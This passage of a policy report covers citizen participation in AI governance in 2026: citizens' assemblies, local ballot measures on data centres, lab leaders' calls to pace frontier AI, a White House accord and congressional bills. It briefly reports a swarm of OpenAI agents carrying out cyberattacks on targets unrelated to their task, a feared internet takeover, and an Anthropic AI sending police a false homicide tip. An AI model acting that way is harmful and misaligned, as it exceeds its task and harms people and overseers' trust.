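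Members presented their report on 8 July. Jared Mead, one of the two council members behind the project, had told Sanford (2026) that the council probably could not adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed the report away (*Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council formally recognised the assembly's work that month. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which announces a November discussion with Mead and others, describes what members approved but no county rule that resulted. Four months is not long for a council that must hold public hearings before it legislates, but residents had been led to expect a reasoned answer, and the council's recognition did not give them one.

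### How agencies turn participation into paperwork

Public agencies can consult people, document the consultation thoroughly and change very little. Pandey and Saxena (2026) call this the "legibility trap" in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. An agency has to account for its consultations, so it records things it can count or sort, such as meetings held and comments received. It chooses these categories before anyone speaks. A worry about data security fits them easily, but there may be no place to record an objection to the agency having the system at all.

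Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about three American programmes. One of these, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses software to score families for risk when somebody reports suspected child abuse. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The people it consulted included its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge. Families whose records the software used do not appear as participants in any of the documents. Other researchers had heard affected families object that the software treats poverty as a sign of danger to children, but the documents do not record this objection.

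Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents spoke against it at several hearings, but the council extended the contract in 2020. A 2021 ordinance required a public hearing and a council vote before the police could adopt new surveillance technology, but it let them proceed without approval in "exigent circumstances", which the police would define.

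Oakland, California, did better. Its council can approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a civilian privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions behind this partial success: the power to refuse was written into law before any dispute arose, the commission was independent of the police, the agency had to justify its request, and the city reviewed compliance every year. But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to provide documents the commission had requested.

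What officials wrote down may differ from what they heard or why they decided as they did. In Detroit, the opponents also seem partly to have lost the argument. A councillor answered them by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and a council can hear an objection properly and still reject it. The evidence from Allegheny is stronger, because the people with most at stake do not seem to have been present.

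Snohomish's assembly was more open than any of these consultations, and its members wrote their own recommendations. But the environmental appendix resembles what Pandey and Saxena describe, since the subject that least fitted the official question ended up at the back of the report. The assembly also did not meet their first condition, because neither its members nor the oversight board they proposed had legal power to stop the county from buying a system.

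### What nobody asked the assemblies

Most of these assemblies dealt with the use of AI in public services or daily life. Taiwan's dealt with what platforms should do about false information. Belgium convened a panel of about 60 people in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The panel had a wider subject, AI's role in Europe, but it too could only give advice. None of these public bodies asked its assembly to decide whether frontier labs should build more powerful models, or how fast. Campaigners have since drawn up plans for an assembly on the pace of AI.

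Convenors have a good reason to stay with smaller questions, because they can act on the answers. Snohomish County can cancel a software contract, but it cannot stop OpenAI from training a model. If a panel had spent three weekends on whether OpenAI should train one, the council would probably have been unable to act on the report and could only have passed it on to someone else.

The convenor's question cannot fully explain what assemblies propose, because the Swiss members chose their own issues. In the survey before their assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and wanted limits on autonomous decisions by AI systems. Yet none of their proposals would directly slow the development of new models. They may have disliked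 the idea, or thought that Switzerland could do little about companies in California. The experts' presentations could also have drawn their attention to other issues.

### A global assembly or many local ones

A global assembly might be the natural answer if no single county or small country can control the AI labs. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) argue that power over AI lies at the global level, while national rules mostly respond to harm after it happens. Both are involved in the Global Citizens' Assembly, a permanent body launched in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It started with climate change and planned to take up AI in early 2026.

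The organisations Connected by Data, Iswe and Kiito published a paper in 2024 on options for global deliberation about AI. It recommended that organisers formally link deliberation to decision-making bodies ("institutional docking"), invest in large-scale deliberation, build ways to learn from each exercise, and work with social movements.

The docking idea became central to the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that Connected by Data runs for now. In its 2026 white paper, summarized in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign asks the leaders of international AI bodies for places to "hear, consider and engage with" the results of public deliberations. This request is modest, because a diplomat could do all three without changing anything or explaining why.

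The campaign's main target is the United Nations' new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In July 2026 the campaign held events in Geneva around the launch of the white paper. On 31 July, according to Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, it issued recommendations for the next Dialogue, with practical steps to support a citizens' track. The Dialogue had therefore probably not yet given citizens a formal place.

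The argument for local assemblies instead is that no global authority exists to carry out a global assembly's decisions. The UN cannot order a company in San Francisco to delay a model. The United States government could, but Americans would have little weight in a global assembly. If 100 seats were allocated by population, about four members would be American and seventeen Chinese. That is fair to the rest of the world, which the results will also affect, but it gives Congress an easy reason to ignore the assembly. A county council, by contrast, can adopt a local assembly's rules within months, and residents can vote against councillors who refuse.

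However, local assemblies have authority mainly because they deal with smaller matters. Many counties could write good rules for chatbots in their offices without affecting what frontier labs build next. National assemblies in the few countries that host these labs would come closer to addressing a large question with a government able to act on the answer, but they would leave out most of the people affected. The Citizens' Track wants both global and local deliberation, and in September 2026 it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

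## Local votes on data centres in 2026

Data centres are buildings full of computers, and AI companies need very large ones to train and run their models. In 2026, voters in dozens of American towns and cities decided questions about data centres directly, and most of these votes were binding. Members of Snohomish County's assembly, by contrast, had to press for their views on data centres to appear even in an appendix.

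### Why people took their objections to town halls

Americans have no vote on OpenAI's next model, but the company needs data centres, and their developers usually need something from local officials, such as industrial zoning or a tax break. In many places, residents can propose a local law by petition or force a public vote on one that the council has passed. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* points out that opponents may be unable to stop Anthropic from distributing Claude, but they can object to a new building at a council meeting. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly used its public health powers to regulate genetic research in 1976.

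These powers often fall short. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several petitions that never led to a vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. Officials in Utah approved a huge project despite local opposition.

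### Port Washington votes on tax deals

Port Washington, Wisconsin, a suburb of Milwaukee, approved a $458 million tax incremental district to support a $15 billion data centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle. The city uses the growth in property tax from such a district to pay for the development. Suppose a field brings in $50,000 a year in tax, and a data centre on it would bring in $5 million. The extra $4.95 million would go towards the project's roads, pipes or incentives before ordinary services.

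In Wisconsin, a residents' group called Great Lakes Neighbors United gathered more than 1,000 signatures for a rule that would require their city to get voters' approval for any new district with project costs above $10 million, or with property already worth at least that much. *Data Center Backlash* (Wattles, 2026) reports that the rule passed on 7 April by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66.4%, with turnout of nearly 51% of registered voters. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the vote as the first of its kind in the country.

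The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce and other business groups sued in January to keep the measure off the ballot. The city, the defendant, also doubted whether the measure was legal. Judge Adam Gerol let the vote go ahead and then dismissed the case on 19 October (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). The business groups could still appeal. They argue that state law already requires public notices, hearings and a review board for these districts, and that another hurdle will send investment elsewhere.

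The rule lets voters veto public funding, but a developer who doesn't want a tax district can build without asking them. It also covers housing and factories. Most importantly, it came too late for the campus that prompted it, which was already under construction. A separate lawsuit against that project's incentives failed in September (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*). The neighbours won a smaller case. *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns* (Gaul, 2026) reported in December that a judge had found the city failed to respond properly to a request for records about the campus and had awarded damages to the resident who sued.

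### Monterey Park bans them altogether

An Australian investment firm proposed a data centre of about 218,400 square feet on Saturn Avenue in Monterey Park, in southern California. The data centre would have needed about 50 megawatts of electricity at its peak and paid the city about $5 million a year in tax. The firm withdrew the project after residents objected for months.

In March the city council voted unanimously to put a permanent ban on the June ballot. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* gives the result as 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88%. The measure amends the city's general plan, its basic document on land use, and only another public vote can lift the ban. This prevents a developer from waiting for a friendlier council, but it also means a future council would need a public vote to approve even a small, quiet data centre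 that most residents might accept.

The ballot measure's stated aims were to protect air quality, drinking water and public health, and to prevent possible increases in electricity and water rates. They did not include slowing down AI.

### Forty-six out of forty-nine

By 13 November 2026, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Ten states held votes on 41 of the measures on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. Of these, 21 were in Ohio and seven in Illinois (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

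Some measures banned data centres outright, and three in Maine paused them for six months. Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio towns banned those using more than 25 megawatts, half of what the Monterey Park project would have needed. Other places required a public vote on projects that would use more than a set amount of land, electricity or water. Two measures in Illinois only expressed opposition.

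The exception on 3 November was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, explains that the proposal would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence. Rejecting these requirements was not quite the same as voting for data centres, and the proposal would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre for which the town rezoned 320 acres in 2025. Mike Swartz, who supported the proposal, said that project had "blindsided" residents. The mayor said the new requirements would also apply to other businesses and would cost too much for such a small city.

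Opponents lost a clearer test on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, upheld two ordinances to finance a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The ordinances allow the town to issue up to $55 billion in bonds and lease the project to the companies behind it, which would make agreed payments instead of property tax. Residents had forced the referendum by collecting 425 signatures against each ordinance. Construction had begun earlier in the year, and the vote did not directly decide whether it would continue. The two Clarksville results bring the year's count to 46 limits in 49 votes.

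Two votes were still to come as of 5 December. Hollis, Maine, was to vote on 8 December on a 180-day pause on new data centres of 2,500 square feet or more. Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on 15 December on banning those that need 25 megawatts or more.

The number of votes against data centres probably exaggerates national opposition, because a town that is happy with its data centre has little reason to hold a vote. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the November measures.

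### What were people voting against?

Surveys show that most Americans do not want a data centre nearby. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% were opposed in March, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant. Their reasons are harder to establish, and campaigners who want to stop AI, protect rivers or break up large companies can all claim the votes as support.

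When Gallup asked opponents of data centres to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, including traffic, a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. The blogger Andy Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI, depending on how far two of Gallup's categories overlap. He concludes that the opposition is mostly about the buildings, and blames years of news coverage that often exaggerated the harm. He also doubts that people oppose data centres to punish technology companies, because Amazon's warehouses are popular.

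*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that people often don't know why they oppose data centres. According to the essay, they distrust AI, big technology companies, big money and new construction in general, and a data centre combines all of these in one building that they can refuse. Its evidence includes polls in which data centres are less popular than coal plants, which do far more harm to their neighbours. People who already oppose a project will also tend to disbelieve its developer's promises about jobs or water.

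The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* provides the best evidence on whether people oppose data centres mainly because they dislike AI. Between early spring and the summer of 2026, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while expectations about AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Frequent users of AI were much less pessimistic about it than people who never used it (29% expected a negative effect, against 54%), but nearly as many of them opposed local data centres (60%, against 64%). If dislike of AI were the main reason for opposition, frequent users should have been much less opposed than non-users.

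Opinions of AI are therefore unlikely to explain most of the opposition, though they could still matter for a minority. A steady dislike of AI could also start to affect local politics once developers propose more data centres. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports a June poll in which opposition to a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the proposal came with AI safety rules. The institute campaigns for such rules, and its question reminded people of them, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some respondents may simply have felt reassured that someone would supervise the project.

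Electricity bills seem to matter less than politicians often assume. In a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, two-thirds expected a data centre to raise prices. But Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that people's views about quality of life were nearly three times as important as any other factor measured. That finding is a little circular, since someone who already opposes a project will probably say it would make the town a worse place to live.

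Many opponents would accept a local data centre in exchange for money. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), the median person who did not support a local data centre wanted a $10,000 tax rebate to change their mind, while 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. Paying everyone in a median-sized county $10,000 would cost $240 million. In the Massachusetts survey about hazardous waste, by contrast, inspections mattered more than money. The surveys covered different facilities and used different kinds of questions, but a developer who offered both money and inspections would have a better chance of winning support than one who offered only money.

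Campaigners have good reason to combine objections to AI with objections to data centres' local effects. Food & Water Action's *The People Have Spoken*, for example, attacks "unregulated AI" along with water use and utility bills. Ballots don't record voters' reasons, so officials can infer little from a vote to limit data centres about how fast people want AI to advance. National polls on pausing AI measure that more directly.

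### Should the neighbours have a veto?

People near a data centre live with the noise, construction traffic and strain on local water and power, while most of the people who use its computers live elsewhere. If the neighbours can refuse, the developer has to offer them something. Mahoney also makes a fairness argument, because data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. Black-led groups in Memphis fought pollution from the site of Elon Musk's xAI. They wanted protection from the pollution and a say in whether such facilities came at all.

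However, a town that rejects a data centre also decides for people who cannot vote there, such as patients at a hospital three states away that the data centre might have helped. The town also gives up tax revenue. That may be a fair choice for its own budget, but it affects schools and services in the wider area if they share the money.

A developer turned away by a well-organised suburb may also move the project to a poorer town that is less able to object, which would defeat the purpose of protecting the people who bear the burdens. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* treats construction moving abroad, to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as the greater concern. It is still unclear how often projects will relocate, since most of these votes are only weeks old. Biotechnology firms stayed in Cambridge despite its strict rules, but data centre developers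 can find another field with a power line more easily than those firms could have replaced their access to Harvard and MIT.

If projects move easily to other sites, a local veto does little to slow AI or harm the country. The objection to local vetoes is strongest when so many places refuse that developers run out of good sites. That had not happened by February 2026. That month, Clark and Halsey (2026) judged in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that ageing power grids and grid connection delays were a far greater risk to construction than local opposition.

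Critics of local control also say the people who take part are unrepresentative. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts for their 2019 book *Neighborhood Defenders*. People who spoke about new housing were more likely than other voters to be older, male, long-standing residents and homeowners, and most opposed it. Speaking at a meeting takes a free evening and some confidence, and the people who would move into the new homes usually don't live in the town yet.

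Meetings about data centres look similarly one-sided. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local meetings were negative. In the Annenberg survey, 61% opposed a local data centre, 14% supported one and the rest had no preference, so 81% of those who took a side were opposed. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development in the November votes. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the places and questions differ, but the comments at meetings seem to have overstated the opposition only moderately.

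A referendum addresses much of the problem that Einstein, Glick and Palmer found. Voting is secret and takes a few minutes, and on 3 November people who had come to choose a senator could also vote on a data centre. In Port Washington 4,081 people voted, far more than could speak at a council meeting. But a referendum excludes everyone who lives outside the town, and voters can't use it to propose a compromise.

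### What a town cannot decide

A town controls only what happens on its own land, even if it wins every vote. If Port Washington had refused its campus, OpenAI could have trained the same model elsewhere, with the same rules for its behaviour. People in Monterey Park will still use AI systems trained in other places, and may lose jobs to them.

Enough refusals could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but they would slow it indiscriminately. A ban on buildings that use more than 25 megawatts applies equally to a centre for medical research and to one for training a more dangerous model. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in the Annenberg survey where more people expected AI to do good than harm, but a town voting on a building cannot favour medical research over other uses of AI.

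## Who has been setting the pace of frontier AI

The frontier labs mostly decide for themselves how fast to develop more capable models, under pressure from competitors and within whatever limits governments set. A town that can refuse a building still can't make OpenAI train its next model more slowly. During 2026, several lab leaders said publicly that they needed to slow down but could not do it alone. President Donald Trump rejected the idea. Executives and officials did most of the arguing, while the public took part mainly through opinion polls.

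### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body appointed by congressional leaders, recommended that Congress establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every kind of intellectual task. The commission made its proposal to Congress in public, whereas nobody did so for the atomic bomb.

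A year later, Trump made the same comparison and acted without Congress. His November 2025 executive order launching the Genesis Mission called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Under the order, the government would build an AI platform for scientific research, share decades of publicly funded data, and form partnerships with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The legal commentary site CAFE points out that the order relied on agencies' existing budgets. Congress had passed several laws authorising Apollo, and it agreed to fund the Human Genome Project after the head of the NIH testified about it. Officials were to settle who would own and profit from the Genesis Mission's inventions only after forming the partnerships.

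The Genesis Mission was public from the start, so Congress can restrict or defund it. But Congress can't control the pace of frontier AI that way, because the labs pay for most of their training with private money. If Congress cancelled the mission, OpenAI could still train its next model on the same schedule.

A full state project would bring more public authority. If Congress openly funded a government laboratory to build AGI, members would know the aim and could vote each year to stop it, as they could with Apollo. The public would also own the result. But the commission proposed a race, so Congress would be authorising speed and could hardly use the same law to decide whether speed was wise. Officials would probably also classify much of the work, so voters would know less about it than they now do about the private labs. Unless the government also took over or restrained those labs,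 they would continue at their own pace.

### The labs say they need to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

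The statement resembles the Franck Report of 1945, but Franck's group had no power over the bomb project. These signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They could have slowed their own laboratories, but they explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

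Two months later, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

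His plan had three steps. Each lab would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He insisted that pacing did not mean halting training.

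Amodei thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could not have learned much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. This is a possible answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because the slowdown would come when there is some evidence of harm but before the most dangerous systems exist. The answer depends on Amodei being right about how close those systems are.

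Amodei also wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that pacing would allow more time for public deliberation. But he was referring to how people use AI, and his three steps leave the pace to companies, evaluators and governments. His precedent for the evaluators is bank supervisors who work inside banks. The law requires banks to admit those supervisors, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in. Amodei did call on governments to require other companies to admit evaluators too.

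*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed and would also bring in independent evaluators. Elon Musk also responded favourably. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects mainly to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A coordinated slowdown could suit the leader, because it makes catching up harder. Amodei himself says one advantage of his plan is that frontier developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. This is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits, though it doesn't show that he is insincere.

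### The president's answer

Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. He told reporters at his Irish golf resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*).

Trump wrote about the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the labs. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reads this as a threat against companies that tried to slow down. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026) gives a milder account of what seem to be the same remarks, in which he said the country did not need to worry about misuse because it could already regulate and prosecute AI companies. The difference matters a lot because it determines whether he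 would be punishing caution or recklessness.

Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding, would have forced a company's lawyers to take the harsher reading seriously. Two bakeries that agree to bake less bread can be prosecuted because their customers will pay more, and two labs that agree to release fewer models might be in similar trouble, even if their reason is safety. The labs had called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, had also quietly opened an investigation into AI's possible harms to consumers.

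On 19 September Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and announced an "AI Force" to look for bad actors, according to Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth*. He asked for the public's view that day only on what to call the technology, in an online poll that offered superior, extreme and supreme intelligence. Ten days later he ordered the government to use a name that had not been in the poll, "Super Intelligence" (the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

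### An accord that is only morally binding

On the same day, 29 September, Trump brought the leaders of the main AI companies to the White House to announce a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord has no legal force and mentions future laws only vaguely.

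The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described internal controls and risk reviews, outside auditors and evaluators, and then a separate review of the auditors' reports by each company's board, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). These measures might well catch a dangerous model, but none of them limits how fast a company builds the next one. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility".

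Only executives and officials helped make the agreement. The public had even less access to an earlier arrangement, the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, drawn up under an executive order of 2 June. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some details of these reviews, such as how to make a biological weapon, have to stay secret, but that is a weak reason for hiding who reviews a model and what happens if it fails.

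The Accord also seems to let the companies meet regularly to agree on safety standards, which Austin calls a soft antitrust waiver. But the morning after the signing, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had attended the ceremony, disclosed an agency investigation whose targets included several of the signatories. Trump soon appointed him to the new Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relations with the same companies. An executive could reasonably conclude that cooperation was safe only while the president approved of its purpose.

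In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The force then announced that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, calling this "not optional". In *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe the announcement as a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system.

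On 3 December the White House set deadlines for AI oversight. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The companies are to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also be tempted to pick a lenient one, a familiar problem in accounting.

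### A standards body with no regulator above it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to coordinate safety tests before models are released and incident reports afterwards. The labs will fund it. They say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

FINRA is also a private organisation funded by its industry, but the law requires most firms that sell shares to the public to belong to it. It generally has to submit rule changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency that publishes them for comment and can reject them. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC. The public's part is small, but anyone can read a proposed rule and object to it, and officials answerable to Congress oversee the result.

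Austin criticizes SAFA because no public agency like the SEC oversees it. If a member released a new model that SAFA's tests suggested was dangerous, SAFA could complain or perhaps expel the company, but no public agency would be responsible for enforcing its verdict. If all the members agreed to make the tests easier, nobody outside would have the authority to stop them. SAFA could still be useful, because engineers at rival labs know the risks better than most officials and can start work before Congress passes anything. Austin doubts that SAFA will ever get public oversight, given the deadlock in Congress and the administration's dislike of slowing down.

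Some executives have offered the public a share of the profits. Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. Such a stake could be worth a lot of money, but the other owners would still hold 95%.

### What Congress might let the government do

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit is a compulsory wait before a lab can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The company also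 delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The 14-day wait is a real but modest slowdown. Anthropic, a private company, adopted it alone and could drop it just as freely.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, none of which is law. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

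| Proposal | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside the companies, liability for models' unintended actions against other people, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

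Approval before release would work somewhat like a reactor licence. It would do less about the danger that worries Amodei most, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Of these proposals, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pace, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time if Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is roughly right.

All of these powers would go to officials. A federal agency writing regulations normally has to publish a draft, take comments from anyone and answer the significant ones, so people could influence the general rules. They would probably have less influence over an urgent decision about a particular model. The liability provision might help people harmed by a model, if the final text lets them sue. People could comment on the rules for a speed limit, but their only vote on whether to have one would be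 through the members of Congress they elect.

### What the polls can and can't settle

In October, Austin cited a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

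Austin gives no sample sizes or full questions, and on this subject the wording could make a large difference. The question behind the 63% result combines two policies and supplies a reason for them. Someone who likes AI but opposes a data centre planned nearby could easily say yes. The Quinnipiac question is better in that it mentions a downside, but "independent safety standards" is vague, and Trump could argue that the Accord's outside auditors already provide them.

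Even a perfectly worded poll would not be a mandate. The people who favour a pause have not said how long it should last, which models it should cover, who would decide that the safeguards were good enough, or what to do if Chinese labs kept going. A legislature has to settle these questions before it can pass a law, and a citizens' assembly could at least study them. Survey respondents don't have to do either, and no one can hold them responsible if the policy goes wrong.

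Officials still owe people a reason for ignoring a majority that lasts several years and holds up when pollsters reword the question. Their authority comes from the same people, who were voting on many other issues too. Sometimes there is a good reason. Congress kept funding Apollo through years of lukewarm polls, but it did so openly. It's too early to say whether opinion on pausing AI is that steady. Two polls with different questions can't establish that, although the 86% leaves a lot of room for error.

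### The case for racing

Trump can reply that Americans elected him, not Amodei. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation. In July 2025 the administration published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins with "Winning the Race". The plan treated winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. This aim was public, and voters can remove the party that chose it.

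There are also serious arguments for the policy. If American labs slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the most powerful AI might end up under an authoritarian government. Amodei accepts this, which is one reason he rejects a pause. He also thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean many more deaths. And antitrust law exists to stop a few powerful companies from agreeing to hold back a product, so a president who enforced it would not necessarily be siding with the industry against the public.

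The argument is right that an elected president has a better claim to decide than a handful of executives, and Karpf, who thinks the race itself is dangerous, also wants Amodei to have less power. It is less convincing that voters have already decided. They chose Trump in 2024, before AI was doing so much to build its own successors and before the attacks by OpenAI's agents. The Action Plan came after that election, and presidents can't normally treat one election as approval of everything that follows. Congress voted on the Moon landing but has not voted on how fast to pursue frontier AI.

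Competition with China is a better reason to refuse to slow down alone than to refuse to seek a joint slowdown. The July signers had asked for efforts toward a joint slowdown, and the administration has done a little in that direction. Amodei applauded it for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

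## Proposals to let citizens set the aims and pace of AI

Most Americans seem to want AI to slow down. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad hints about which policy people would choose. Between June and September 2026, political theorists, a legal scholar and a blogger published four proposals for letting citizens work out more of the details.

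| Proposal | Who takes part | Who convenes it | What they decide | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-tier consultation | Chatbot users, then people in online discussions, then citizens' assemblies and voters | AI companies first, then governments and the United Nations (UN) | What AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it | A global AI constitution without legal force |
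| Global witness | An assembly that represents humanity's diversity | Someone independent of labs and national governments | How fast frontier AI should advance | Rivals have more reason to trust each other to slow down |
| Constitution council | 100 Americans chosen by lot | The US government | Which three model constitutions qualify | Labs adopt one or forgo some federal contracts |
| Divided tasks | A citizens' assembly | Not specified | Values, limits on emergency powers, and whether institutions acted properly | Experts diagnose incidents, and officials act within the limits |

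### Starting with the chatbots

The first plan in the table is the most ambitious. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, would ideally hold meetings in person in as many countries as possible and finish with a global assembly. She doubts there is time for that, so she would begin with the companies whose chatbots already reach about a billion people a month. Her procedure has three tiers:

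1. Within a few months, chatbots ask people around the world what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a short draft constitution, and report separately on regions that disagree.
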